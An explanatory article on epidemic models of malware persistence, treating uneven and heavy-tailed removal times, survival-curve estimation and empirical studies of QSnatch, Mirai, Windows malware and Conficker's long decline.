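# Heavy-tailed and uneven removal times in models of persistent malware

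## Removal times and the constant-rate assumption

Self-copying malware spreads between computers much as a contagious disease spreads between people, and researchers have long described both with the same family of equations. The equations include both the spread of infection from infected machines and its removal by people or programs. They usually treat removal as a constant chance per day that applies to every infected machine, however old its infection. When some infections end within days and others last for years, a single rate fits both groups poorly.

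A host is any machine, account or installed software agent that can carry an infection. Its removal time is how long an infection lasts, whether it ends through cleaning, a reset, shutdown or retirement. A laptop that catches a worm on Monday and has its operating system reinstalled on Friday has a removal time of four days, while a forgotten server might have one of six years.

### The SIR and SIS models

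Epidemic models sort hosts into compartments. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), a host that loses the infection becomes immune, while in the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible) it can catch the same infection again. For malware, SIR fits if the owner deletes the worm and patches the hole it came through, and SIS fits if the owner only deletes the worm. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, by Draief and Massoulie, treats cured hosts as no longer susceptible. *Computer Viruses*, an early IBM study by White, Kephart and Chess (1995), returns each cleaned PC to the uninfected pool.

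Let s and i be the shares of hosts that are susceptible and infected. Let β be the number of hosts that one infected host would infect per day if all the others were susceptible, and let g be the removal rate per day. If hosts mix at random, the infected share in the SIR model changes as

di/dt = βsi − gi,

where s can only fall, because nobody returns to it. The SIS model has no immune hosts, so every host that is not infected is susceptible, s = 1 − i, and

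di/dt = βi(1 − i) − gi.

In both equations the term with β is the flow of new infections and gi is the flow of removals.

The reproduction number R0 is the average number of new infections that one typical infection causes when almost all hosts are uninfected. An infection produces β new ones a day for an average of 1/g days, so R0 = β/g. The infected share grows at first if R0 is above 1 and shrinks if R0 is below 1, so R0 = 1 is the persistence threshold. In the SIR model, even an infection above the threshold eventually runs short of susceptible hosts and ends. In the SIS model, it can settle at a steady level, i = 1 − 1/R0, where new infections replace removed ones. An infection sustained by continuing transmission in this way is endemic.

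White and colleagues simulated a virus among 100 machines, both above and below the threshold. When the virus spread five times as fast as people removed it, the number of infected machines rose and then levelled off (the SIS formula gives a plateau of 80 for that ratio). When it spread 10% more slowly than people removed it, it reached a few machines and vanished. But the threshold describes average behaviour. An infection with R0 above 1 can still disappear by chance while only a few hosts carry it, as Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues note in *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2015).

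### What a constant hazard implies

Two functions describe removal times in general. The survival function S(t) is the share of infections that last longer than time t. It starts at 1 and falls as infections end. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which infections that have already lasted until t end at that moment:

h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t).

If 1,000 infections reach their twentieth day and 30 of them end within the next day, the hazard at that age is about 0.03 per day.

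The constant-rate model sets h(t) = g for all hosts and at all ages of infection. The shape of S(t) then follows in a few lines, and *Global convergence of COVID-19 basic reproduction number* gives the derivation for a human disease. Over a very short interval δ, an infection survives with probability 1 − gδ. Time t contains t/δ such intervals, so the infection survives all of them with probability (1 − gδ) raised to the power t/δ. As δ shrinks towards zero this becomes

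S(t) = exp(−gt).

The mean removal time is the area under the survival function, which equals 1/g when the removal rate g is constant. At g = 0.1 a day, the mean is ten days, half of infections end within a week, and 5% last longer than 30 days. About one in seven quadrillion lasts longer than a year.

A constant hazard also means that an infection's age does not help predict how much longer it will last. The chance that an infection of age t survives a further time u is S(t + u)/S(t) = exp(−gu), which does not depend on t. A machine that has carried a worm for three years would be as likely to be clean by next week as one that caught it this morning. Anyone who has run a large network will doubt this, because a machine that has gone three years without cleaning is probably one that nobody maintains.

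Modellers assumed a constant removal rate mainly because it simplifies the mathematics. If the age of an infection does not affect its removal, a model can calculate tomorrow's number of infected hosts from today's number alone. Otherwise, the model has to track when each individual caught the infection, as Vergu, Busson and Ezanno (2010) explain in *Impact of the Infection Period Distribution on the Epidemic Spread*. A constant rate is also easy to estimate, as the inverse of the average removal time. Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, call the assumption "mathematically very convenient" but unrealistic for most infections. Modellers have also used it out of habit. *Fast and principled simulations of the SIR model on temporal networks* says it uses exponential recovery times to follow the field's standard, not for realism.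 White and colleagues described their malware models as "purposefully simple", which was reasonable for a first attempt to explain why most viruses stayed rare.

The standard objection in epidemiology is that the exponential distribution implied by a constant removal rate is too spread out, which is the opposite of the problem raised by long-lived malware. Many human infections last a fairly predictable time, so patients rarely recover on the first day and mostly recover near the average. Wearing and colleagues compared epidemics with the same R0 of 5 and the same mean infectious period, and found that the exponential version took off more slowly, peaked lower and lasted almost twice as long as one with tightly clustered periods. Their remedy, a hazard that rises with age, would fit even less well for malware that lingers on neglected machines, because the hazard there probably falls with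 age. Their finding that the mean alone does not determine the course of an epidemic still applies to malware.

### The theory of 1927

None of this required a new theory. The SIR equations come from Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, who began with something much more general. They assumed that a patient's chance of recovering or dying changes as the illness goes on, and that infectivity changes too. They grouped the sick by the time since infection and let a different fraction leave each group at each step. The share of patients still ill at a given age is then the product of the shares that stayed ill through every earlier step. With very short steps the product becomes

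S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(a) da),

which is the survival function for any hazard whatever (Kermack and McKendrick wrote it as B). They noted that the area under it gives the average duration of a case.

Kermack and McKendrick assumed constant rates only later in the paper, as a special case. They used them to fit a curve to weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. The curve roughly matched the figures, but they listed constant rates among the assumptions that the epidemic did not strictly meet, and they warned against using the fit to estimate the constants. They then returned to varying rates and proved that a threshold exists there too, with the infectivity at each age of infection, weighted by the share of cases still active at that age, replacing the ratio β/g.

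Later writers mostly kept the special case of constant rates. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, complain that people often cite the 1927 paper as if it contained only the SIR model, and *Compartmental Epidemiological Models* (2026), a tutorial, makes the same correction. Malware models also use constant rates. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) moves devices among five states, including a vaccinated one, at constant rates. It lists the treatment rate for infected devices, a number between 0 and 1, as an assumption. This is a defensible way to study the effect of more or less treatment, but it cannot show what happens when some devices receive treatment promptly and others hardly ever do.

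### Two groups of hosts

A small example shows how far uneven removal can depart from the constant-rate model. Suppose that 90% of infections sit on hosts that get cleaned at a rate of 0.1 a day and 10% on hosts that get cleaned at 0.001 a day. The fast hosts might be office computers with a security team, and the slow ones machines without an attentive owner. Within each group the hazard is constant. For all infections together,

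S(t) = 0.9 exp(−0.1t) + 0.1 exp(−0.001t).

The mean removal time is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 days. The slow hosts account for 100 of those 109 days, although they are only a tenth of all hosts.

Averaging the rates instead of the times gives a very different answer. The average rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0901 a day, and its inverse is 11 days. A modeller would make this mistake without noticing if they watched a batch of new infections for a day or two, saw about 9% of them end each day and took the inverse. If infected hosts transmit at a constant rate, R0 is proportional to the mean removal time, so the estimate of R0 would be too low by a factor of almost ten.

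Using the correct mean in a constant-rate model does not repair the shape:

| Age of infection | Two-group example | Exponential, mean 109 days | Exponential, mean 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 43% | 91% | 41% |
| 30 days | 14% | 76% | 7% |
| 100 days | 9.1% | 40% | 0.01% |
| 1 year | 6.9% | 3.5% | practically 0 |
| 3 years | 3.3% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

*Share of infections that last longer than the given age.*

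The exponential with the right mean greatly overestimates the number of remaining infections at first and underestimates it after about nine months. After a year, 6.9% of the two-group infections remain, against 3.5% for the exponential, and after three years the two-group share is several hundred times larger. The exponential with a mean of 11 days fits well for the first ten days, so a short study could easily seem to confirm it.

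The overall hazard falls from 0.09 a day at the start to 0.03 after a month and almost exactly 0.001 after 100 days. It falls because infections on fast hosts are removed sooner, not because any host becomes harder to clean. By day 100, more than 99.9% of the surviving infections are on slow hosts. An infection's age therefore helps predict how much longer it will last. On average, a new infection lasts 109 days, while one that has already lasted 100 days lasts nearly 1,000 more.

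### What counts as a heavy tail

The two-group example does not have a heavy tail in the strict sense. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* (Nair, Wierman and Zwart) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of any exponential. For removal times, this means that the ratio S(t)/exp(−μt) must grow without bound for every positive μ. Equivalently, −log S(t)/t, the average rate of decline up to time t, must come arbitrarily close to zero as t increases.

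In the two-group example, the overall removal rate settles at 0.001 a day. Once the fast hosts are clean, the curve is an exponential with a mean of 1,000 days, and an exponential with a smaller rate, say 0.0005, eventually lies above it. In any mixture of finitely many groups, each with its own constant positive rate, the final rate is that of the slowest group. Removal in such a population is heterogeneous, meaning that its rate differs between hosts, but the tail is still light.

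Even a simple exponential produces long infections if its rate is low. If every host had a constant removal rate of 0.001 a day, 69% of infections would outlast a year and 16% would outlast five, with no unevenness between hosts. The length of the longest infections is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail, which depends on whether the rate of decline keeps falling towards zero.

Under a power law, the share of infections remaining at time t, S(t), falls in proportion to t raised to a negative power. Tang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SIS Epidemic Modelling on Homogeneous Networked System*, use two heavy-tailed distributions of recovery times, the power law and the lognormal, in the SIS model alongside the exponential. If a power law has exponent −1.5 and, like the two-group example, has 6.9% of infections left after one year, it has 0.22% left after ten years, compared with 0.26% in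 the two-group example. At twenty years, the power law has more than ten times as many infections left as the two-group example, though both shares are below 0.1%.

Nair and colleagues remark that people from five different communities are likely to give five different definitions of "heavy-tailed." *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate (2020)*, for instance, uses a textbook rule that any distribution with a decreasing hazard is heavy-tailed. The two-group example is heavy-tailed by that rule. The choice of definition matters because the strict one implies infections on every time scale, with no slowest rate at which the remaining infections are eventually removed, while a falling hazard alone implies only that the hosts differ or that infections become harder to remove as they age.

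### Two ways for malware to persist

Malware can remain in a population for years because transmission replaces the infections that people remove, or because nobody removes the old ones. In an SIS model with β = 0.2 and g = 0.1 a day, R0 is 2 and the malware persists indefinitely, with half of all hosts infected at any time. Yet the average infection lasts ten days, and 95% of the original infections have ended after a month. If 100,000 infections are instead distributed as in the two-group example and transmission stops, R0 is zero, but about 6,900 of them remain after a year and 260 after ten years.

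A count of infected hosts may not show whether removal is slow or is fast but nearly offset by new infections. When few hosts are infected, the SIS equation makes their number change at the rate β − g, where β is the transmission rate and g is the removal rate. A decline of 0.1% a day could mean that there is no transmission and removal runs at 0.001 a day, or that removal runs at 0.1 a day and transmission at 0.099, just below the threshold. The total would follow the same curve in both cases. After a month, 97% of today's infections would remain in the first case but only 5% in the second, where new infections would have replaced nearly all the rest. This difficulty arises with Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in 2008 and took many years to decline. Resolving it requires knowing how long individual hosts stay infected.

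A virus scare in 1992 probably uncovered old infections that ordinary removal had missed. News reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on 6 March, and a very large number of people checked their computers in the two weeks before. White and colleagues recorded an unprecedented jump in virus reports during that time. People found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo. White and colleagues thought that many of these infections would have been discovered within weeks anyway, but that the search probably also reached systems whose infections might have gone unnoticed for a very long time. They inferred this from the timing of reports and did not measure removal times, so the size of that group is unknown.

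The distinction affects what a defender should do. Blocking transmission will end an endemic infection whose hosts get cleaned quickly, but it won't remove malware from an infected machine that nobody checks. The two kinds of persistence can also reinforce each other, since a host that stays infected for three years can infect others throughout that time.

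## Measuring how long individual hosts stay infected

To measure removal times, researchers have to follow individual hosts from the start of an infection to its end. Nobody watches hosts continuously, so researchers usually work from dated sightings of infected hosts. In *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022) derived removal times from such sightings for 760 customers of one Dutch internet provider.

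### From sightings to removal times

Researchers first decide what counts as one host. Most sightings identify hosts by IP address, which is unreliable because providers reassign addresses and several machines can share one. In the Dutch study, the provider received a daily report of infected addresses from Shadowserver, a non-profit that collects data on malware, and matched each address to a customer account. The account number stayed the same when the address changed, but it covers a whole household or office. If a customer cleans one laptop while another carries the same malware, the record shows a single long infection.

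Measured infection times also depend on how infected machines are detected. Researchers can detect them from outside, by behaviour such as sending spam, or from inside a botnet (a network of infected machines under an attacker's remote control), by intercepting its communications. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) explain in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* that outside methods cover many kinds of malware but raise false alarms, while inside methods are accurate but cover one botnet at a time. A false alarm that never recurs looks like an infection that ended at once, and false alarms can be common. Raftopoulos (2014), in *Extrusion Detection*, reports a false positive rate of 15% for a detector that looks for infections in a network's security alerts, and calls that rate low.

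Researchers normally measure an infection from the first sighting of the infected host to the last. This underestimates its duration, because the host caught the malware before the first sighting and lost it after the last. A host that appears in only one daily report gets a removal time of zero days.

Sightings can also stop while the infection continues. Van Eeten and colleagues used a spam trap, an internet domain that exists only to attract spam. Some providers block home computers from sending mail directly, so infected machines on their networks can no longer reach the trap under their own addresses. A researcher who relied on the trap alone would wrongly record a wave of removals on the day the block began.

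Measuring how long a host stays infected requires a rule for gaps between sightings. Asghari (2010), in *Botnet Mitigation and the Role of ISPs*, gives the example of a machine that sends spam on a Monday and again on the Thursday. It may have been infected the whole time, or someone may have cleaned it before it was reinfected. Asghari wanted to compare providers by the average length of infections, but dropped the measure after some tests because refining it would have taken too much work.

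A simple calculation helps in choosing the rule. Suppose that an infected host appears in the reports with probability p on any day, independently of other days. The chance that it stays silent for k given days although it is still infected is

(1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 0.3, the chance of three silent days in a row is 34% and the chance of 14 is 0.7%, so a two-week limit is reasonable but a three-day limit is too short. At p = 0.1, the chance of 14 silent days is still 23%. An infection that lasts for years also has many chances to go silent, so a short limit splits the longest infections into shorter ones and makes the tail look lighter than it is. Repeating the analysis with several limits is worthwhile because it shows how much the results change.

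Rodríguez and colleagues measured each infection from the first sighting to the last, which counts any gap as infected time. If a device keeps catching the same malware, this can join several short infections into one long one. A model that uses the joined duration and also includes transmission counts each reinfection twice, once as a new infection and once as extra time in the old one.

Some infections are still active when a study ends. Their durations are censored, meaning that only a minimum is known, such as 50 days. Rodríguez and colleagues marked infections seen during the last 14 days of their study as censored, because a host last seen a few days before the end might have been still infected but silent.

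### A survival curve by hand

Simple averages underestimate how long infections last when some are censored, because leaving those out discards mostly long infections, and treating them as finished understates their length. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. Their estimator includes each censored host for as long as it was observed, then drops it from the calculation without counting a removal.

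At each age tᵢ at which at least one removal happens, let nᵢ be the number of hosts still infected and under observation just before that age, and dᵢ the number of removals. The estimated survival function is the product

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all tᵢ up to t.

Kermack and McKendrick built their survival function from the same kind of product, with known rates where Kaplan and Meier use observed shares.

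In an example with ten infections, six ended after 2, 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 days. The other four had not ended when observation stopped, at ages of 9, 20, 45 and 90 days.

| Age (days) | Under observation | Removed | Share that stay infected | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 44% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 22% |

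*A Kaplan-Meier estimate for ten infections, four of them censored.*

Between day 5 and day 12, the number of hosts under observation falls from eight to six because of the removal on day 5 and the censoring on day 9. The censoring does not change the curve on day 9, but it makes each later removal lower the curve more because fewer hosts remain under observation.

An estimated 44% of infections last longer than 30 days. Leaving out the four unfinished infections would have given 17% (one in six), and treating them as finished would have given 30%. The estimated median, the age at which the curve first falls to half or below, is 30 days, compared with 8.5 days among the six finished infections alone.

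The right-hand end of the curve is much less reliable than the left. After day 60 it depends on a single host, and the usual standard error (Greenwood's formula) for the estimate that 22% of infections remain is about 18 percentage points. Beyond day 90 there is no estimate. This affects the reproduction number, which depends on the mean removal time and therefore on the whole area under the curve. The area up to day 90 is 39 days. If the remaining 22% of infections lasted another 1,000 days on average, the mean would be about 258 days, which is consistent with the data.

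The method also assumes that censored hosts would have lost their infections at the same rate as those still under observation. This is plausible when a study ends on a fixed date, but doubtful when customers disappear from the records by changing provider, because people who switch may look after their devices differently.

### Windows malware, Mirai and QSnatch

Rodríguez and colleagues selected infections that began between May 2020 and May 2021. Of the 760 customers, 425 had Windows malware, 107 had Mirai and 228 had QSnatch. Mirai is a malware family that infects cameras, video recorders, routers and similar devices. QSnatch infects QNAP network-attached storage devices, which are small file servers used in homes and offices. The Windows group combines about 20 families, including Conficker, because some had fewer than ten cases.

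| | Windows malware | Mirai | QSnatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 425 | 107 | 228 |
| Mean duration (days) | 36 | 19 | 108 |
| Standard deviation (days) | 76 | 36 | 110 |
| Lower quartile (days) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Median (days) | 0 | 1 | 76 |
| Upper quartile (days) | 26 | 24 | 181 |
| Longest (days) | 359 | 182 | 365 |
| Clean by the end | 97% | 100% | 91% |
| Still infected after 180 days (Kaplan-Meier) | about 10% | practically none | about 30% |

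*Infection times in the study by Rodríguez and colleagues.*

The paper's text gives Mirai's standard deviation as 76 days, but its table gives 36. The table must be right, because the standard deviation cannot exceed about 56 days if durations lie between 0 and 182 days and average 19. The 76 is probably a Windows figure included by mistake.

The median duration of the Windows infections is zero because at least half of them appeared on only one day. A tenth lasted more than 180 days, and these account for much of the 36-day mean. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, but for Windows malware and Mirai the standard deviation is about twice the mean. This is a first sign of uneven removal, even before comparing the data with fitted distributions. QSnatch infections lasted much longer, but their standard deviation is close to their mean, so longer infections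 are not necessarily more uneven in length.

The mean for QSnatch is also too low because it includes the 9% of the 228 infections that had not ended, whose durations were measured only up to their last sighting.

The three groups differ in what it takes to remove the malware. Mirai sits in a device's working memory, which a restart clears, but the device can be reinfected unless the owner also changes the password or otherwise closes the security hole. QSnatch writes itself into the system files and the list of scheduled tasks, so it restarts with the device. It also redirects firmware updates and can block QNAP's removal tool. QNAP's removal instructions list 84 separate actions, which the Dutch provider condensed into nine steps. Windows malware also survives a restart, but a routine antivirus scan may delete it without the owner noticing.

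The survival curves separate early, with nearly 80% of QSnatch infections remaining after a week, compared with roughly half or fewer in the other groups. Rodríguez and colleagues checked the difference with the log-rank test. At each age when removals happened, the test compares the number in each group with the number expected if the hazards were equal. For example, if 60 QSnatch and 40 Mirai infections remain at some age and five end, we would expect three of the five to be QSnatch. The test then adds up the differences across all ages. It gave a chi-squared statistic of 96.22 for QSnatch against Mirai and 80.27 for QSnatch against Windows malware. If the hazards were equal, the probability of values this large would be far below one in a billion. The test does not identify the shape of the curves.

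An accident at the provider showed how much of the delay in removing QSnatch came from customers not knowing they were infected. The provider normally emails customers the day after their devices appear in the Shadowserver report, but during the study a move to a new system delayed some emails at random. Rodríguez and colleagues could reconstruct the email dates for 51 of the QSnatch customers they interviewed. Of these, 24 cleaned their devices within two days of the first email. Nine of the 24 had by then been infected for 31 to 241 days because the email came late. None of the interviewed customers had acted before hearing from the provider.

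Another 21 customers received two to nine emails, and six received 11 to 18 and stayed infected for 128 to 273 days. One had been abroad without remote access to the device, one rarely read the mailbox, and one at first doubted that the message was genuine.

So the hazard for QSnatch was close to zero until someone read the provider's email, and then it was very high. The 108 days reflect the provider's notification system as much as the malware. Infections would probably be shorter if a provider always wrote the next day, and they would be far longer if it never wrote. A modeller who uses the figure for another network is also assuming the same notification system there.

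The customers were also unusual. More than half of the 57 people interviewed worked in IT, and most found the steps easy, which would hardly be true of the general public. All the interviewees whose end dates were available had cleaned their devices by the end of the study, compared with 89% of the other QSnatch customers. A log-rank test found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.08), but the interviews still miss people who never cleaned up, who would reveal the most about very long infections.

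Every customer in the data eventually received a notification, so the study has no comparison group of customers who were never notified. It covers a single provider in a single country. Because the study lasted a year, it could not record any infection as longer than 365 days, and only customers whose infections began in the first half of the year could contribute to the curve beyond six months. About 20 QSnatch infections had not ended when observation stopped, so their total durations are unknown.

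### Why a snapshot over-represents long infections

Rodríguez and colleagues followed a cohort, a group of infections that they tracked from first sighting. It is often easier to take a snapshot, which lists every host infected today and how long each has been infected. The two methods can give very different answers for the same population, because a snapshot over-represents long infections. An infection that lasts 1,000 days is a hundred times as likely to be under way on a given day as one that lasts ten days.

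The size of the distortion is easy to calculate in a steady state, in which new infections arrive at a constant rate and balance removals. Let T be the removal time of a new infection and E[·] the average over all new infections. The chance that a snapshot catches an infection is proportional to T, so the average full length of the infections it catches is E[T²]/E[T]. On average the snapshot falls halfway through them, and their mean age is therefore

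E[T²] / (2E[T]).

An exponential distribution with mean m has E[T²] = 2m². In the two-group example, where the group means are 10 and 1,000 days,

E[T²] = 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 2,000,000 = 200,180.

The mean removal time is 109 days, so the mean age in a snapshot is 200,180/218, or 918 days.

| | Cohort of new infections | Snapshot of current infections |
|---|---|---|
| Share on slow hosts | 10% | 92% |
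| Median | 8 days | 607 days |
| Mean | 109 days | 918 days |
| Longer than 30 days | 14% | 89% |
| Longer than 300 days | 7% | 68% |

*The two-group example in a steady state. The cohort column gives removal times and the snapshot column gives ages so far.*

Half of all new infections on this network end within about eight days, but someone who surveyed the machines infected today would conclude that infections typically last well over a year. Both descriptions are correct, because the survey covers the machines a defender will find today rather than following a cohort of newly infected ones. A model's removal term should be estimated from the cohort.

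The distortion depends on how uneven the removal times are. If c is their standard deviation divided by their mean, the mean age in a snapshot is E[T](1 + c²)/2. With a constant hazard, c is 1 and the mean age equals the mean removal time, so a modeller who assumes a constant hazard will see no reason to distinguish them. In the two-group example, c is about 4, so the mean age is several times the mean removal time. For a power-law S(t) with exponent −1.5, E[T] is finite but E[T²] is infinite, so the mean age keeps growing as the malware gets older.

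None of this holds exactly outside a steady state. During a fast outbreak, most current infections are recent, however long they will eventually last. After transmission stops, the remaining infections get older every day.

Many data sets fall between a cohort and a snapshot, because they include every host seen infected during some period. If the period has length w, an infection that lasts T has a chance of inclusion proportional to T + w. In the two-group example, 29% of the infections collected over one year would be on slow hosts, compared with 10% in a cohort and 92% in a snapshot.

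A snapshot can still contribute to a Kaplan-Meier curve if the infection start dates are known and someone keeps tracking the hosts afterward. Each host should count as under observation only from the age its infection had reached on the day of the snapshot. A host that was already 400 days into its infection provides no information about the chance of staying infected for the first 400 days, because it had to stay infected that long to be in the snapshot.

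### Trend Micro's 300 days

In September 2009 the security company Trend Micro reported that, of around 100 million compromised IP addresses it had analysed, half were infected for at least 300 days and 80% for at least a month. The industry had previously put the average infection at about six weeks. CircleID's *Latest Study Suggests Computers Remain Infected Far Longer Than Previously Suggested* quotes Trend Micro's announcement.

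Press reports turned this into different statistics. SC Media's *Study* describes something like a cohort, with 80% of compromised computers still infected after 30 days and nearly 50% after ten months. The Register's *Malware lingers months on infected PCs* gives 300 days as the median length of an infection. Rik Ferguson, an adviser at Trend Micro, calls the same figure the average in Infosecurity Magazine's *Compromised machines stay compromised*. The median and mean differ greatly for skewed data, as in the two-group example, where the median is eight days and the mean is 109.

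None of these accounts explains how Trend Micro chose the addresses or dated the start of an infection, so it is unclear whether the figures describe a cohort or a snapshot. SC Media quotes Dave Rand, the company's chief technology officer, as estimating that criminals controlled more than 100 million computers, which suggests a list of current infections, but the number could also be a total collected over several years. Rand co-authored the study by van Eeten and colleagues, whose spam trap logged 138 million addresses between 2005 and 2008, although nothing shows that Trend Micro used the same data. Ferguson also mentions a peak at around 13 months and takes it as a sign that corporate machines stay compromised. A snapshot would contain such a peak if a large outbreak had happened 13 months earlier.

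The figures have other weaknesses. Trend Micro followed addresses rather than devices, as Hines (2009) points out in *Net Infestation Continues to Spread*. The Register describes many of these addresses as "infected (or repeatedly infected)" for more than two years, so some of the long infections may be several short ones with gaps between them.

The estimate of mean removal time depends heavily on whether the figures describe a cohort or a snapshot. If they describe a cohort, half of infections lasted at least 300 days and another 30% lasted at least 30 days, so the mean is at least 159 days. If they are ages in a steady-state snapshot, the mean is at most 150 days and could be far less. This is because the share of ages below 30 days, which is 20%, equals the area under S(t) up to day 30 divided by the mean, and that area cannot exceed 30 days because S(t) is never above 1. In a snapshot,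 the two-group example would show even older infections than Trend Micro's data, with 89% older than a month and 68% older than 300 days, even though most of its new infections end within days.

Ferguson thought either the earlier estimates were wrong or infections had changed. Both the six-week average and the 300-day figure could also have been right, if one came from new infections and the other from current ones.

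## What Conficker's long decline shows about removal

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, and its operators lost control of it within months, but nearly a million machines still carried it six years later. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), the main analysis of the decline, found that the number of infected machines within most countries fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. A constant-rate model with a low removal rate would produce the same pattern, so Conficker's long survival does not prove a heavy tail.

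### A worm without operators

Conficker spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. Each infected machine scanned the internet for unpatched machines without a firewall and copied the worm to them. A third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then the worm's authors had released a second version, which also spread through USB devices and through shared network folders with weak passwords. Conficker disabled many of the tools that would normally have removed it by turning off Windows updates and popular antivirus products and blocking access to security websites.

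Every day, each infected machine used a formula to generate 250 new domain names and tried to contact them. The operators needed to register only one of them to send instructions. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and others formed the Conficker Working Group, which worked out the names in advance and registered or blocked them. Two slips in March let the operators update some of the machines to a version that generated 50,000 names a day and could also receive updates directly from other infected machines. In April they used this version to sell fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought. They later abandoned the botnet.

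Cutting off the operators did not clean any machines or stop the worm from copying itself. In a typical country, the number of infected machines kept growing until the end of 2010. No patch, arrest or other event explains the timing of this peak, so Asghari and colleagues think the worm had run out of vulnerable machines.

### Sinkhole records from 62 countries

Defenders directed the domains they had seized to sinkholes, servers that log every machine that tries to connect. Asghari and colleagues obtained the logs from February 2009 to September 2014. Hardly anything except Conficker contacted these domains, so false alarms were rare, and most infected machines made contact about once a day. The operators were gone, so the later part of the record reflects cleanup and the worm's own spread rather than a contest between attackers and defenders.

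The logs identify machines only by IP address. Dark Reading quotes an early warning from Shadowserver that one address might represent a hundred infections or a hundredth of one. In Germany a customer's address typically changed every 24 hours, while in the Netherlands it could stay the same for months. One German machine could therefore be counted as seven machines in a week. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, the sinkhole logged 12 million addresses, while about a million machines were infected.

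Asghari and colleagues limited counting the same machine more than once by counting the unique addresses in each hour and averaging the hourly counts, since few machines change address within an hour. An hourly count misses every machine that is switched off or silent that hour, but it still gives the right rate of decline if the share of machines it misses stays about the same.

The sinkholes were sometimes out of service, usually for hours but once for several weeks, which made the count drop temporarily. To remove these drops, Asghari and colleagues compared each weekly value with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% that differed most. They divided the counts by each country's number of broadband subscribers. They studied 62 countries, including nearly all members of the OECD and the European Union, plus others with many infections. They left out India, where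 providers often put many customers behind one IP address, and Malaysia, where the counts dropped for months at a time, probably because of filtering.

### Growth, peak and decay

Asghari and colleagues described each country's record with a curve in two parts. Up to the peak, at time tₚ, the number of infected machines follows logistic growth:

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))).

Growth is nearly exponential at first, at rate r, and slows as the number approaches a ceiling K. It is halfway there at time t₀. After the peak the number decays exponentially from its height H:

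N(t) = H exp(−γ(t − tₚ)).

The decay rate γ measures how fast the count falls. It may be lower than the removal rate g because new infections may replace some of those that end.

The curves fitted well, with an R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) between 0.95 and 1 in every country. Exponential decay is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the later counts for Russia, Belarus and Germany lie close to such a line. China was an exception. Its count dropped suddenly near the end of 2010, which may have happened because machines moved to a newer kind of address that the sinkhole could not record.

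The median decay rate was 0.009 a week, which amounts to a decline of 37% a year. The number of infected machines fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest.

| | Slow country | Median country | Fast country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay rate per week | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| Decline per year | 23% | 37% | 50% |
| Time to halve | 2.7 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
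| Left after ten years | 7.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

*Decay rates from Asghari and colleagues, with the consequences if each rate stayed constant.*

Asghari and colleagues also tried an SIR model and a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long equipment lasts. Both had a lower adjusted R² in almost all countries, and their estimated parameters were unstable for some countries. The SIR model fitted reasonably well, but several combinations of infection and removal rates could fit the same record equally well, so it could not be used to compare how fast countries cleaned up. It also assumes that no machine is reinfected, although reinfection was a serious problem for some companies.

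Asghari and colleagues fitted their alternatives to the worm's whole rise and fall, and preferred the two-part curve because it captured the height of the peak and the decay better. They did not compare exponential and Weibull distributions for the removal of individual infections. So although a Weibull distribution of removal times can have a hazard that falls with age, the Weibull result is not evidence against a heavy tail.

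### Why some countries declined faster

By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had set up national anti-botnet centres to speed up removal. Finland had run a similar programme since 2005. A typical centre collects data on infected machines, passes it to internet providers so they can notify their customers, and offers help through a website or call centre.

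Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of the centres on Conficker. Countries with a centre were scattered across the whole range of decay rates. A Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compared the decay-rate rankings of countries with and without a centre, gave p = 0.54. If the centres made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about half the time.

With so few countries in one group, the test could easily miss a modest effect. The result is evidence against a large effect, such as a doubling of the decay rate in every country with a centre. The German centre opened only in 2010, and its staff said that much of the country's response to Conficker had come earlier.

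Home internet providers' networks held between 64% and 89% of the infections in these countries in 2010, so Asghari and colleagues rejected the explanation that the infections were in places the centres did not reach, such as company networks. In the Netherlands, the providers' share fell from 72% to 37% by 2013, so infections disappeared faster from their networks than from others. The two largest Dutch providers ran their own cleanup programmes, which may have helped.

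Providers may also have ignored the data. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed on Conficker sightings, but a provider had little reason to spend money cleaning up a botnet that no longer did anything. Asghari and colleagues consider this a mistake, because an old infection shows that a machine is vulnerable to new ones. Over six weeks, 15% of the addresses in the sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a more recent and more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker logs. Changing and shared addresses may inflate that overlap, but it was still 6% when they compared the logs day by day.

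Notifying customers did not always work. Two North American providers reported that some customers repeatedly ignored messages about Conficker and that others were reinfected soon after cleaning. The QSnatch customers in the Dutch study responded better, but many of those interviewed worked in IT, and QSnatch was an active threat to their files.

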